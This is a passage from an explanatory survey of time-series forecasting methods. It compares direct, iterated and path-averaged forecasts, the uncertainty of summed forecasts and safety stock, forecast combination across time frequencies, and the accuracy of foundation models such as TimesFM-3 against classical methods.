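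Path averaging was usually better for the five indicators that follow the business cycle most closely: industrial production, employment, unemployment, income and consumption. It was not as consistently better for retail sales and housing starts, which also measure real activity. For the M2 money stock, consumer prices and producer prices, the most accurate model at 6, 9 and 12 months was always a direct one, usually a random forest.

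The largest gains from path averaging were around 30%, mostly for cyclical indicators and longer horizons. Gains were measured with a version of R², so a 30% gain means the squared error fell by 30% of the target's variance. If the direct forecast's squared error were 90% of that variance, path averaging would reduce it to 60%, and the root mean squared error would fall by 18%. Most gains were smaller. When direct forecasts beat path averages from the same machine learning method, the difference was usually not statistically significant, so the evidence for direct inflation forecasts is weaker than their winning every comparison at 6 to 12 months suggests.

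The random forests' choice of predictors fits this explanation. For income and employment, they relied on one set of predictors for the first month, another for months two to four, and a third for months five to 12. The path-average forecasts also relied on the target's own recent values more than twice as much as the direct forecasts did. For inflation and money growth, persistence accounted for about three quarters of the predictors' total importance at every horizon, so there was little difference between horizons for separate models to capture.

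Much of the advantage of path averages came during and after recessions. In the three recessions from 1990 onwards, direct forecasts of 12-month employment growth stayed close to the long-run average, while path averages followed the fall and the slow recovery sooner. Three recessions are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because the models for the first few months respond strongly to the latest data.

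Path averaging takes more computing time, since a 24-month forecast needs 24 models, each tuned separately, but it produces a forecast for every month, which a direct model of the total doesn't.

In *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which one neural network takes the horizon as an input, so that neighbouring horizons share parameters. In simulations of three very noisy processes, its estimation variance was roughly 40% to 55% lower than that of separate models for each horizon. For a linear autoregression, though, iteration was still more accurate.

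Goulet Coulombe and colleagues left out iterated forecasts, so their results don't show which of the three approaches is best. A forecaster who is unsure can average them. A method by In and Jung averages iterated and direct forecasts of daily product sales over 28 days. Łapiński and Ziółkowski (2025) report in *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* that using both improved accuracy.

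### Smaller steps mean more iterations

A year is 12 monthly steps or 365 daily ones. Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, argues that daily data improve the estimates by providing more observations, but make iterated forecasts worse by adding more steps over which errors can compound. If an autoregression has a true coefficient φ and the estimate is too high by δ, the forecast h steps ahead is off by the latest value times

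(φ + δ)^h − φ^h

The error at each step grows exponentially only if φ + δ is greater than one, although Moreira calls this exponential divergence. With φ = 0.9, δ = 0.02 and a latest value 1 above average, the error is 0.09 at step 12 and practically zero at step 365. These errors accumulate in the forecast total, which is too high by 0.8 after 12 steps and by 2.5 after 365. By then, the total's error has stopped growing.

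Errors in the trend are more dangerous. If a model overstates the daily trend by 1 unit, its forecast for the last day of the year is 365 units too high, and its daily forecasts are 183 units too high on average.

The study forecast a year's Portuguese public spending on IT services with ten methods and six sizes of time step. The table shows the average percentage error in the yearly total for five of the methods:

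| Method | Monthly steps | Weekly steps | Daily steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 16.1 | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Holt-Winters (smoothing with trend and seasons) | 19.0 | 65.5 | 425.9 |
| ARIMA with an extra predictor | 20.7 | 32.5 | 32.6 |
| Rolling mean | 22.4 | 31.3 | 31.1 |
| LSTM (recurrent neural network) | 19.7 | 34.6 | 4.4 |

Holt-Winters failed badly with daily steps, even though its average error per day was small compared with its average error per month. A forecaster who needs a total should therefore measure the error of the total.

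The evidence that iteration is the cause is weaker. The rolling mean, which Moreira classes as non-recursive, also got worse with smaller steps, and the neural network was by far the most accurate method with daily steps. Its accuracy is surprisingly good for a year-ahead forecast of a noisy series, and the result comes from one series and one random seed, so it needs replication.

### How uncertain the total is

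To set a safety margin, a planner needs to know how large the error in the forecast total might be. The common shortcut is to multiply the standard deviation of one-period errors by the square root of the number of periods. This is correct if the errors in the sum are uncorrelated and equally variable. The errors of forecasts made on the same date rarely meet both conditions because they share some of the same shocks.

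Suppose weekly demand follows a one-lag autoregression with φ = 0.8, and the error in next week's forecast has a standard deviation of 100 units. Multiplying 100 by the square root of the number of weeks gives a standard deviation of 200 units for the error in a four-week total. Using the correct variance for each week but ignoring the correlations between the weekly errors gives 265, and the true standard deviation is 435.

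In this example, the week-ahead errors are uncorrelated from one week to the next, so a planner could test them, find no correlation and still understate the uncertainty by more than half. The shortcut can also overstate the uncertainty. If φ were −0.5, because customers who buy early in one week buy less in the next, the true figure would be 148 units.

The square-root rule works better when a forecaster predicts changes and adds them up to get a level, if the errors in the changes are nearly independent. In *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (2026), six neural forecasters predicted changes in 16 datasets. After 336 steps, their average error was 14 times the one-step error, compared with about 18 times under the square-root rule. In the paper's simulations, moderate, short-lived correlation hardly affected how fast the error grew, but it did affect the error's size. If the correlation between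 neighbouring errors is 0.35 and fades geometrically, the standard deviation of their sum over many steps is about 1.44 times what the rule gives.

To better estimate the variance of the total's forecast error, a forecaster using a direct model can take the variance of its past errors, which are already errors of the total. With separate models for each period, the forecaster can, for each past date, add up the errors of all the forecasts made on that date, then take the variance of these sums. This includes every covariance without estimating any of them individually.

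An iterated model can simulate whole paths, as in the earlier example of Australian gas production. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) uses such simulations to get the distribution of quantities such as a national total or a four-week count. A version of its model that forecast every horizon without iterating was less accurate at every horizon.

Simulation uses a short record efficiently but relies on the model being right. In the example with the hidden persistent component, the one-lag model implies an error variance of 332 for the 12-month total, but the actual error variance is 385. Past errors in the total would eventually show the difference, but ten years of data contain only ten separate annual totals, so a standard deviation estimated from them would have a standard error of about 24%.

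### Safety stock

The usual formula for safety stock, the extra inventory that a company holds in case demand exceeds the forecast, relies on the square-root rule:

safety stock = service factor × standard deviation of weekly errors × √(lead time in weeks)

To limit the chance of running out to 2%, the planner in the example would use a service factor of 2.05 and hold about 410 units. The chance of running out would actually be 17%, and limiting it to 2% would take about 890 units.

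In *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026) studied a consumer goods company that used this formula. Successive weekly errors had a strong positive correlation for 50.3% of the 153 products and a strong negative correlation for only 0.7%. In the positive group, the correlation averaged 0.35 and reached 0.69. If the correlation fades geometrically as the weeks get further apart, the standard deviation of a four-week total exceeds the formula's result by 29% at the average correlation and by 64% at the highest.

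Their method replaces the weekly errors with cumulative ones. The company fixes its production plan four weeks ahead, so a decision made in week t has to rely on forecasts made in that week for weeks t + 4 to t + 7. The relevant error is

E_t = Σ (y_{t+h} − ŷ_{t+h|t}), summed over h = 4, 5, 6 and 7

where ŷ_{t+h|t} is the forecast made in week t for week t + h. If the forecasts were 100 units a week and sales turned out to be 110, 115, 95 and 120, the cumulative error is 40. The sum leaves out forecasts one to three weeks ahead, which are usually more accurate but come too late to change production.

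Repeating this for every week from 2021 to 2024 gives about 200 cumulative errors per product. Neighbouring errors share three weeks of sales, so all 200 contain little more information than the 50 or so that don't overlap. Fifty errors are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 10%, but too few to learn much about rare, very large errors.

Fernández-Palacios and colleagues then fitted a distribution to each product's cumulative errors and simulated 2025 under the company's production constraints. Average inventory was 9.9% lower than with the company's method, and peak inventory was 19.1% lower. The share of demand met on time rose from 96.7% to 97.4%, short of the 98% target, but the share of weeks without a stockout fell from 96.1% to 95.3%.

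The new method also changed the service target, allowed for biased and lopsided errors, and adjusted the stock to the size of the forecast, so these figures don't measure the benefit of using cumulative errors alone. Allowing for positive correlation would normally raise safety stock, so the reduction in inventory presumably came from the other changes. The simulation also left out 65 of the 218 products on sale, including 23 with severely overoptimistic forecasts and 21 for which the method recommended more than a month's sales as safety stock.

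The margin can shrink as the period goes on, because part of the total is already known. In the example with φ = 0.8, the standard deviation of the four-week total falls from 435 units to 206 after two weeks. *A comparison of combination forecasts for cumulative demand* (Utley and Gaylord May, 2010) used partial totals of this kind from a manufacturer and combined forecasts with a regression that minimises absolute errors. The combination was more accurate than common alternatives that also used partial demand data.

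## Combining forecasts made at different time frequencies

A forecaster who has monthly data and needs a yearly total can add up the data before fitting a model, instead of adding up monthly forecasts afterwards. Statisticians call this temporal aggregation. Some forecasters forecast the same series at several frequencies and combine the results, arguing that monthly data show seasonality while annual data show the trend with less noise.

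Suppose monthly sales rise by 1 unit a month on average, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 10. The trend is almost invisible in month-to-month changes, which average 1 with a standard deviation of about 14. Changes between consecutive annual totals average 144 with a standard deviation of about 49, making the trend obvious.

Annual totals make it easier to choose the right model, although aggregation adds no information. Software that uses only the monthly data may select a model with no trend. But if the model is a straight line, fitting it to ten years of these monthly figures estimates the trend slightly more precisely than fitting it to the ten annual totals.

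There are two ways to aggregate a time series. Non-overlapping aggregation divides it into separate blocks, so monthly sales of 10, 12, 11, 14, 13 and 15 become quarterly totals of 33 and 42. Overlapping aggregation moves a three-month window forward one month at a time and gives 33, 37, 38 and 42. Ten years of monthly data yield 10 annual totals without overlap and 109 with it. But neighbouring overlapping totals share 11 of their 12 months, and the latest month appears in only one total.

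### Averaging forecasts or their parts

Andrawis, Atiya and El-Shishiny tested combining monthly and yearly forecasts in *Combination of long term and short term forecasts* (2011). They turned monthly series into yearly ones, forecast both, and compared several ways of combining the two forecasts. They used data on monthly tourist arrivals in Egypt from 33 source countries, along with the total. The combinations were generally more accurate than the forecasts they combined.

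They removed the seasonal pattern from the monthly data before combining, because a yearly forecast has no seasonal pattern. Suppose the monthly model forecasts 90 arrivals in a typical month and July is normally 40% busier, while the yearly model forecasts 1,200 for the year, or 100 a month. Averaging the monthly model's July forecast of 126 with the yearly model's 100 gives 113, which loses more than half of the July peak. Averaging 90 and 100 first and then applying the July factor gives 133.

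In *Improving forecasting by estimating time series structural components across multiple frequencies*, Kourentzes, Petropoulos and Trapero (2013) object that this approach treats the seasonal pattern as fixed, though it may change. Their multiple aggregation prediction algorithm (MAPA) instead combines the structural components of the forecasts.

For quarterly data, MAPA first averages the series over blocks of one, two, three and four quarters. It then fits an exponential smoothing model at each frequency and splits each forecast into a level, a trend and a seasonal effect. Finally, it averages each part across frequencies and adds up the averages. It includes a seasonal effect only from frequencies that divide the year evenly into at least two periods. For next quarter, the parts might be:

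| Block length | Level | Trend | Season | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 28 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| 2 quarters | 27 | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 quarters | 27 | 1 | none | 28 |
| 4 quarters | 26 | 2 | none | 28 |
| MAPA | 27 | 1 | 5 | 33 |

A plain average of the four forecasts would be 30.5 because it would count the missing seasonal effects as zeros. However, MAPA does count the trend as zero when a model has none. One model that wrongly omits or includes a trend therefore has a limited effect on the combined forecast.

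Kourentzes and colleagues compared MAPA with ordinary exponential smoothing on annual, quarterly and monthly series from the M3 competition, an earlier forecasting contest, and on half-yearly American economic series. The table shows the change in MASE when MAPA averages the parts by their mean:

| Data | Short horizons | Medium horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual (up to 6 years) | +4% | −7% | −12% |
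| Half-yearly (up to 4 years) | −9% | −12% | −11% |
| Quarterly (up to 2 years) | +19% | −1% | −8% |
| Monthly (up to 18 months) | +9% | 0% | −3% |

MAPA helped most at long horizons, where the trend matters most. It helped less at short horizons, probably because the levels from longer blocks react too slowly to recent changes. For monthly data, the original series gets only a twelfth of the weight in the level. The comparison also depends on the error measure, and by average percentage error MAPA was about 1% better than exponential smoothing even at short monthly horizons. Kourentzes and colleagues suggest averaging MAPA with ordinary exponential smoothing to forecast well at both short and long horizons.

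### Temporal hierarchies

MAPA needs a method that splits forecasts into parts, but the approach in *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2015) works with forecasts from any source, including managers' judgement. It treats the year as a total and its months or quarters as components, then reconciles the forecasts with the MinT formula.

For monthly data, Athanasopoulos and colleagues forecast totals over 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 months. This gives 28 forecasts for each year, whose errors have 406 variances and covariances, but each past year provides only one set of errors. They therefore ignore the covariances and suggest three ways to set the variances. The first estimates all 28 separately, the second estimates one for each frequency, and the third, structural scaling, makes each variance proportional to the number of months in the total.

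Suppose the quarterly forecasts are 20, 25, 30 and 35, the half-year forecasts are 48 and 66, and the annual forecast is 121. The three frequencies imply annual totals of 110, 114 and 121. With structural scaling, reconciliation gives:

| Period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 121 | 115 |
| Half-years | 48 and 66 | 48 and 67 |
| Quarters | 20, 25, 30 and 35 | 21.5, 26.5, 31 and 36 |

The reconciled annual forecast, 115, is the simple average of 110, 114 and 121. In every temporal hierarchy, structural scaling gives each frequency equal weight in the annual total and keeps the forecasts coherent. If the error variances are estimated instead, the weights depend on past accuracy. If the variances were 10 for a quarter, 25 for a half-year and 100 for a year, the weights would be 0.45, 0.36 and 0.18, and the annual forecast would be 113.5.

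Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition. The table shows the change in MASE relative to separate, unreconciled forecasts at each frequency. The annual forecasts cover one year and the others 18 months.

| Forecasts | Exponential smoothing, adding up months | Exponential smoothing, temporal hierarchy | ARIMA, adding up months | ARIMA, temporal hierarchy |
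|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | −12.1% | −18.5% | −25.4% | −30.2% |
| Half-yearly | 0.0% | −6.9% | −2.9% | −9.4% |
| Quarterly | +3.2% | −3.4% | −2.6% | −8.1% |
| Monthly | 0.0% | −5.0% | 0.0% | −3.7% |

Adding up monthly forecasts already achieved most of the large annual gains, so those gains mostly reflect how poor the annual models were. The temporal hierarchy reduced errors by about 4% to 7% compared with adding up monthly forecasts. On the 756 quarterly series, the version with one variance per frequency was only 1% to 2% better than adding up quarterly forecasts, and with ARIMA forecasts, structural scaling did worse than adding up.

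The gains were larger for 13 weekly series on demand for UK emergency departments. The hierarchy reduced MASE relative to separate ARIMA forecasts by 17% one week ahead, 19% over four weeks, 16% over 13 weeks and 43% for the annual total. The annual models had only three full years of data, and the test included only one annual forecast per series, so the 43% is weak evidence of the gain to expect with longer records.

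In *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation*, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto (2020) reconcile forecasts across components and frequencies together. For the 95 quarterly series of Australian GDP in their experiment, this means adjusting 665 forecasts for each year.

### The case for adding up high-frequency forecasts

If the high-frequency model is right, combining its forecasts with lower-frequency ones can't improve on it. Neubauer and Filzmoser prove a version of this in *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* for a high-frequency series that follows a one-lag autoregression. They forecast the next low-frequency total and derive the exact covariances between the forecast errors at both frequencies. With those covariances, MinT gives the low-frequency forecast no weight and adds up the high-frequency ones.

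The error of the annual forecast is the error of the summed quarterly forecasts plus an uncorrelated difference. The covariance between the two errors therefore equals the variance of the summed forecasts' error, so the formula for combining two forecasts gives the annual forecast a weight of zero. The same reasoning applies to a direct forecast that ignores component data.

If the quarterly coefficient is 0.8 and shocks have variance 1, adding up quarterly forecasts predicts the annual total with an error variance of 18.9. The best model of annual totals has an error variance of 23.1, which is 22% higher, and it uses no information that the quarterly forecasts lack.

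The argument also works for other models, but only if the high-frequency forecasts are the best possible given the whole past of the series. The forecaster must know the right model and its parameters, and MinT must use the true error covariances.

Neubauer and Filzmoser relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations with four short periods in each long one. With coefficients above 0.5 and 100 long periods of data, adding up the short-period forecasts reduced the mean squared error of the total by 17% relative to the low-frequency model, and MinT with an estimated covariance matrix reduced it by 15%. With 20 long periods, the reductions were 11% and 6%. MinT fitted the training data better than adding up did but was less accurate on new data, as expected when it must estimate weights whose best value is zero.

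The evidence from real data is weaker. They compared adding up with three versions of reconciliation on five datasets. One version uses the sample covariance matrix, another is OLS, and the last shrinks the correlations between errors and keeps only their main patterns. The table shows the typical change in mean squared error over all frequencies on new data, relative to unreconciled forecasts:

| Data | Series | Adding up | Sample covariances | OLS | Main patterns only |
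|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 23 | −2% | −2% | −2% | −4% |
| Smart-fridge food sales | 122 | +4% | +1% | −1% | 0% |
| M3, quarterly | 756 | −9% | −13% | −11% | −19% |
| Australian prisons | 8 | −40% | −30% | −14% | −1% |
| Australian tourism | 525 | +1% | −2% | −1% | −1% |

Adding up was best only for the prison data, which had eight series. On Australian wool production, it more than doubled the mean squared error of the annual forecasts. OLS raised that error by 11% but cut the error of the quarterly forecasts by 42%. The wool test covered only six years of one series.

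### When the high-frequency model is wrong

Small errors in a monthly model can add up over a year, and the annual data may reveal them. Athanasopoulos and colleagues simulated monthly series with a drift, based on a model of Belgium's public deficit, and varied how much the forecaster knew. The table shows the change in root mean squared error for the annual forecasts, relative to a separate annual model. The forecast horizon increased from one year to ten as the history got longer.

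| How the forecaster chose the models | Method | 4 years of data | 12 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right model, estimated parameters | Adding up months | −5% | −10% | −7% | −3% |
| | Temporal hierarchy | −4% | −8% | −6% | −3% |
| Automatic ARIMA | Adding up months | −64% | −1% | +6% | +28% |
| | Temporal hierarchy | −66% | −5% | −3% | 0% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | Adding up months | −21% | +69% | +102% | +150% |
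| | Temporal hierarchy | −25% | +2% | +1% | −2% |

When the forecaster knew the right model, adding up the monthly forecasts was slightly better, as Neubauer and Filzmoser's result implies. When software chose the model, it often missed the drift in the noisy monthly data, and the sum of the monthly forecasts became less accurate as the horizon lengthened. The temporal hierarchy avoided most of this error by giving weight to the annual model, in which the drift was detectable. It also reduced the error of the monthly forecasts, by 17% for exponential smoothing with 40 years of data.

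With only four years of data, the annual model was the inaccurate one, and both methods improved on it greatly. Combining frequencies reduces annual accuracy by about 1% to 2% when the monthly model is right, but can prevent very large errors when the monthly model is wrong.

In Neubauer and Filzmoser's simulations, leaving autoregressive terms out of the model made the summed forecasts much less accurate, but choosing the wrong number of lagged shocks had little effect. Including too many autoregressive terms did little harm, because the estimated coefficients on the unnecessary terms were close to zero. A forecaster who plans to add up monthly forecasts should therefore err towards including more autoregressive terms.

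### When aggregation helps

Rostami-Tabar, Babai and Syntetos (2021), in *To aggregate or not to aggregate*, asked when a forecaster should aggregate the data before forecasting instead of adding up forecasts. They assumed that demand follows an autoregression with one lag and one lagged shock, and that the forecaster uses simple exponential smoothing, which is often the wrong model for such demand. They calculated the mean squared error for histories of 24 to 500 periods and horizons of 2, 7 and 12.

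The answer depended mostly on autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own past values:

| Autocorrelation | Effect of aggregating the data |
|---|---|
| Negative | Error up to 34% lower |
| Alternating between positive and negative | Error up to 31% lower |
| None | Error up to 13% lower |
| Positive | Error higher |

When autocorrelation is positive, the latest observation is especially useful, but aggregation blends it with older ones. When autocorrelation is negative, high and low months partly cancel in the total, so the aggregated series is steadier. The gains from aggregation were larger at longer horizons. Overlapping aggregation was more accurate than non-overlapping aggregation when the history was short, but the two became almost equally accurate as the history grew.

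When a series has no autocorrelation, part of the gain from aggregating probably comes from how the study started the smoothing. The best forecast of such a series is its long-run average, but the study started from the first observation, and a single month is a noisier starting point than a total of several months. Starting from the average of the first few years might make the gain much smaller.

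Rostami-Tabar and colleagues checked these results on 5,092 long monthly series from M4, a large forecasting competition held in 2018. Forecasting without aggregating was more accurate for every history length and horizon they tried. Nearly all of these series had strong positive autocorrelation, so the test supports the advice not to aggregate such series but provides no evidence about the other cases.

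Aggregation is more clearly useful for products that rarely sell. If a spare part has a 20% chance of selling in any month, independently of other months, about half of all quarters and 93% of years include a sale. Nikolopoulos and colleagues found in 2011 that aggregating such sales data into longer periods could make forecasts considerably more accurate.

In *Forecasting for lead-time period by temporal aggregation*, Rostami-Tabar, Goltsos and Wang (2023) used far more of the M4 data: 24,000 quarterly, 48,000 monthly and 4,227 daily series. They forecast totals over several periods with automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA models. Adding up forecasts for individual periods was more accurate than either kind of aggregation for about half of the series, and for up to three quarters of some groups of daily series.

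They also combined the three forecasts, using either equal weights or weights that an algorithm updated after each forecast. The table shows the average MASE for the monthly series with exponential smoothing, relative to adding up monthly forecasts:

| Months in the total | Non-overlapping | Overlapping | Equal weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.38 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
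| 6 | 1.14 | 1.36 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.07 | 0.85 |

A forecaster may not be able to achieve the 15% gain from updated weights at 12 months. The algorithm started with no record of past errors and updated the weights every month, but the error of a 12-month forecast is known only a year later. Because the M4 test period for monthly data is 18 months long, no forecaster could have seen the result of one 12-month forecast in time to weight another. The algorithm therefore seems to have used errors before they would have been available. This problem is much smaller for two-month totals, where updating the weights gave almost no gain.

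Equal weights did worse than adding up monthly forecasts on the M4 data, although they often did better in the temporal hierarchies on M3 data. The two averages contain different forecasts. For a 12-month total, the M4 average gave two thirds of the weight to forecasts from aggregated data, whose errors were about 30% larger than those from adding up monthly forecasts. The M3 hierarchies gave the annual model only a sixth of the weight. They also included four intermediate frequencies, at which separate models were often more accurate than adding up monthly forecasts.

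## Whether any single method dominates

Even the most consistent stacking method came first on only 20 of Bosch and colleagues' 50 datasets. Whether any method is nonetheless best overall depends on whether "best" means the lowest average error over many series, the lowest error on every series, or an error that is never far above the lowest.

Suppose half of a company's products have sales that vary randomly around a known average, and the other half have sales that follow an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8. Every series has a variance of 1. The best forecast for a random product is its average. For a persistent product, it is the average plus 0.8 times the latest deviation from it. If the forecaster can't tell which products are which, the mean squared errors are:

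| Forecast | Random products | Persistent products | All products | Worst ratio to the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.78 |
| Average plus 0.8 times the latest deviation | 1.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Equal-weight combination of the two | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.44 |

The combination has the lowest error over all products and the smallest worst-case error, but it isn't the best forecast for either kind of product. A forecaster who could tell the two kinds apart would do better, with an average error of 0.68.

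Even a perfect model cannot give the closest forecast every time, because chance affects each outcome. If sales are normally distributed, the rule for persistent products gives the closer forecast of a random product's next value 38% of the time.

### Why no method should be best everywhere

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning as the reason no single method dominates. In the version in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), all classifiers perform equally well when averaged over every possible probability distribution. Suppose a price can only rise or fall each month, and every sequence is equally likely. After any history, half of the sequences continue with a rise and half with a fall, so every forecasting rule is right half the time.

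*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that these theorems measure a rule's performance only on cases outside the training data, so reproducing past data does not improve its score. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a related result. For any learner with a limited sample, there is a task that has a perfect solution but gives the learner at least a 10% chance of an error rate of 10% or more.

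Neither result rules out a best method for real series. The average over all distributions includes those in which the past doesn't help predict the future, whereas electricity demand tomorrow evening will probably resemble demand this evening. *Telescope* (2023) concludes from the theorem and the known weaknesses of forecasting methods that no method is best for all kinds of series, but the theorem supports this conclusion by little more than analogy.

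Evidence from forecasting itself is more persuasive. *GRATIS* (2019) cites studies going back to 1973 that link each method's accuracy to the characteristics of the series. Even for the same series, the best method can change with the horizon, as it did for household consumption.

A flexible method could avoid this problem if it had enough data to identify the process that generated the series. With 100 observations, the estimated autocorrelation of a random series has a standard error of about 0.1, so a forecaster is very unlikely to mistake the series for one with an autocorrelation of 0.8. With six observations, the standard error is about 0.4 and mistakes are common.

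Which method is best also depends on the error measure. Suppose a spare part sells no units in 70% of months and 5 units in the others, with no pattern. Always forecasting zero gives a mean absolute error of 1.5 and a mean squared error of 7.5. Always forecasting the average, 1.5 units, gives 2.1 and 5.25. Forecasting zero minimizes the mean absolute error, while forecasting the average minimizes the mean squared error.

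Accuracy may not be what the user needs. In the M6 competition of 2022 and 2023, teams forecast the relative returns of 100 stocks and funds and also chose investments. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios on average, and that the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts.

### From M4 to M5

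*A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Miller, Aldosari and colleagues, 2024) reports that purely machine-learning methods did poorly in the M4 competition of 2018. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network won, and the other top entries were combinations of statistical methods. In M5, which ended in 2020, all of the top 50 methods used machine learning. Several of the leaders were still combinations that included boosted decision trees.

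Machine learning improved in the two years between M4 and M5, but the data also changed. M4 contained 100,000 series of many kinds, while M5 contained related daily sales from one retailer, so a single model could learn from thousands of similar products. Each competition also scored forecasts over only one test period, and another period might have changed the rankings.

### The case for one general model

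A company with 10,000 series can't study each one. A time-series foundation model, which is a pretrained network such as TimesFM-3, can forecast a new series without further training or choosing a model. Its training also helps with short histories. Six observations are too few to estimate persistence, but a model trained on many similar series may have learned which pattern is more likely, and can forecast a value between the possible patterns when it hasn't.

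Recent results support this argument. *Timestral* (2026) reports that, as of 15 October 2026, one model with 209 million parameters ranked first among the compared models on three broad benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench, by both error measures used for each.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) breaks results down by eight structural features of the series. TimesFM-3 ranked first on at least five of the eight in every set of tests. On GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, it led on six and trailed Toto 2.0 by less than 1% on the other two. That is close to being best on every kind of series, at least among foundation models.

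Foundation models can also transfer to unfamiliar data. Yu, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting*, forecast how often one step in a business process directly follows another, using records of four real processes. Foundation models with no extra training generally had lower errors than models trained from scratch on the same records. Fine-tuning them on those records often improved accuracy only slightly.

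### TimesFM-3 on simulated series

Google Research released TimesFM-3, which has about 330 million parameters, on 31 August 2026. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, compared it with classical methods on simulated series, which it can't have seen in training. Researchers can rarely be sure of that with public data. Only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate foundation models had never appeared in any model's training data, according to a count the paper cites.

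They simulated nine processes, including autoregressions, seasonal series, a sudden change of level, growth that levels off and demand for a product that rarely sells. Histories of 24, 48, 96 or 200 periods made 36 scenarios, with 200 series in each, or 7,200 in total. Every method forecast the next 12 periods. The table compares each method's MASE with the lowest in the same scenario:

| Method | Scenarios won | Median ratio to the lowest error | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without two-year seasonal series |
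|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 10 | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 2 | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 2 | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Equal average of ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta | 2 | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |

Seasonal naive repeats the value from a year earlier, and Theta won the M3 competition. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in fewer than half of the scenarios, but its error was never more than 1.31 times the lowest. Each classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the lowest in one or more scenarios.

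Automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing failed worst on seasonal series with only two years of monthly data. Even when an exponential smoothing process had generated the data, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for seasonal naive. Two years of data were too few for the software to fit a seasonal model, so it fitted a non-seasonal one.

With four or more years of data, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on a seasonal ARIMA process. ARIMA given the true structure, with only the parameters left to estimate, beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 scenarios with ARIMA data, so specialist knowledge still helps forecasters who have it.

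Part of TimesFM-3's worst-case advantage came from how the comparison was set up. The classical methods were given the seasonal period of 12, which made seasonal naive very accurate on the short seasonal series where ARIMA failed. In a later check with randomly varied parameters, the classical methods had to test for seasonality themselves, and the worst ratios were almost equal, at 1.58 for ARIMA and 1.55 for TimesFM-3. The gap narrowed because the best method in ARIMA's worst scenario was less accurate, not because ARIMA had improved.

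The equal average of three classical methods won only 3 of its 30 significant comparisons with TimesFM-3. Two of the methods failed together on short seasonal series, and Theta failed on long ones because it assumes a fixed seasonal pattern. The median of the three forecasts did slightly worse than the average. But no combination in the study included TimesFM-3, so the result doesn't show whether a forecaster should use it alone or average it with other methods.

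The result also does not extend to foundation models in general. The worst ratios of four other foundation models ranged from 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 to 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, about as bad as ARIMA's or worse.

#### Rare sales and long horizons

For the product that rarely sells, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method, but always forecasting zero had an even lower MASE. TimesFM-3 forecasts the median, which is near zero when about 70% of periods have no sales, so a company that stocked to this forecast would keep running out.

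Under squared error, the average of past sales was more accurate than TimesFM-3's median forecast. The average of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles was about as accurate as the average of past sales. Sales in this simulation were independent over time, which favours simple methods like averaging past sales, so TimesFM-3 might do better where sales come in clusters.

Ebrahim and colleagues also extended the horizon to 48 periods. Excluding the process that levels off, the worst ratio in periods 25 to 48 was 1.41 for ARIMA and 1.80 for TimesFM-3. On the process that levels off, with 200 periods of history, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last period, while the series stayed near 200. The two other foundation models in this test also forecast a decline. Planners who use these models to forecast monthly data more than about two years ahead should check that the results are plausible.

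#### Real data

On the official test period for 1,000 monthly M4 series, TimesFM-3 was about as accurate as the entries ranked fifth to seventh in 2018, and behind the best four. The table shows the MASE when each method could use only the latest part of the history:

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| TiRex (another foundation model) | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
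| Equal average of three classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| FFORMA, second in M4 | – | – | 0.889 |

The classical average lost badly in the simulations, but it matched TimesFM-3 on real monthly series with at least 48 months of data. Those series mix trend, season and noise, and apparently cause fewer of the extreme failures that hurt the average in simulation. FFORMA's learned weights gave the lowest error of all, but the leading methods differed little, and a test of average ranks couldn't separate ten of the 22 methods compared.

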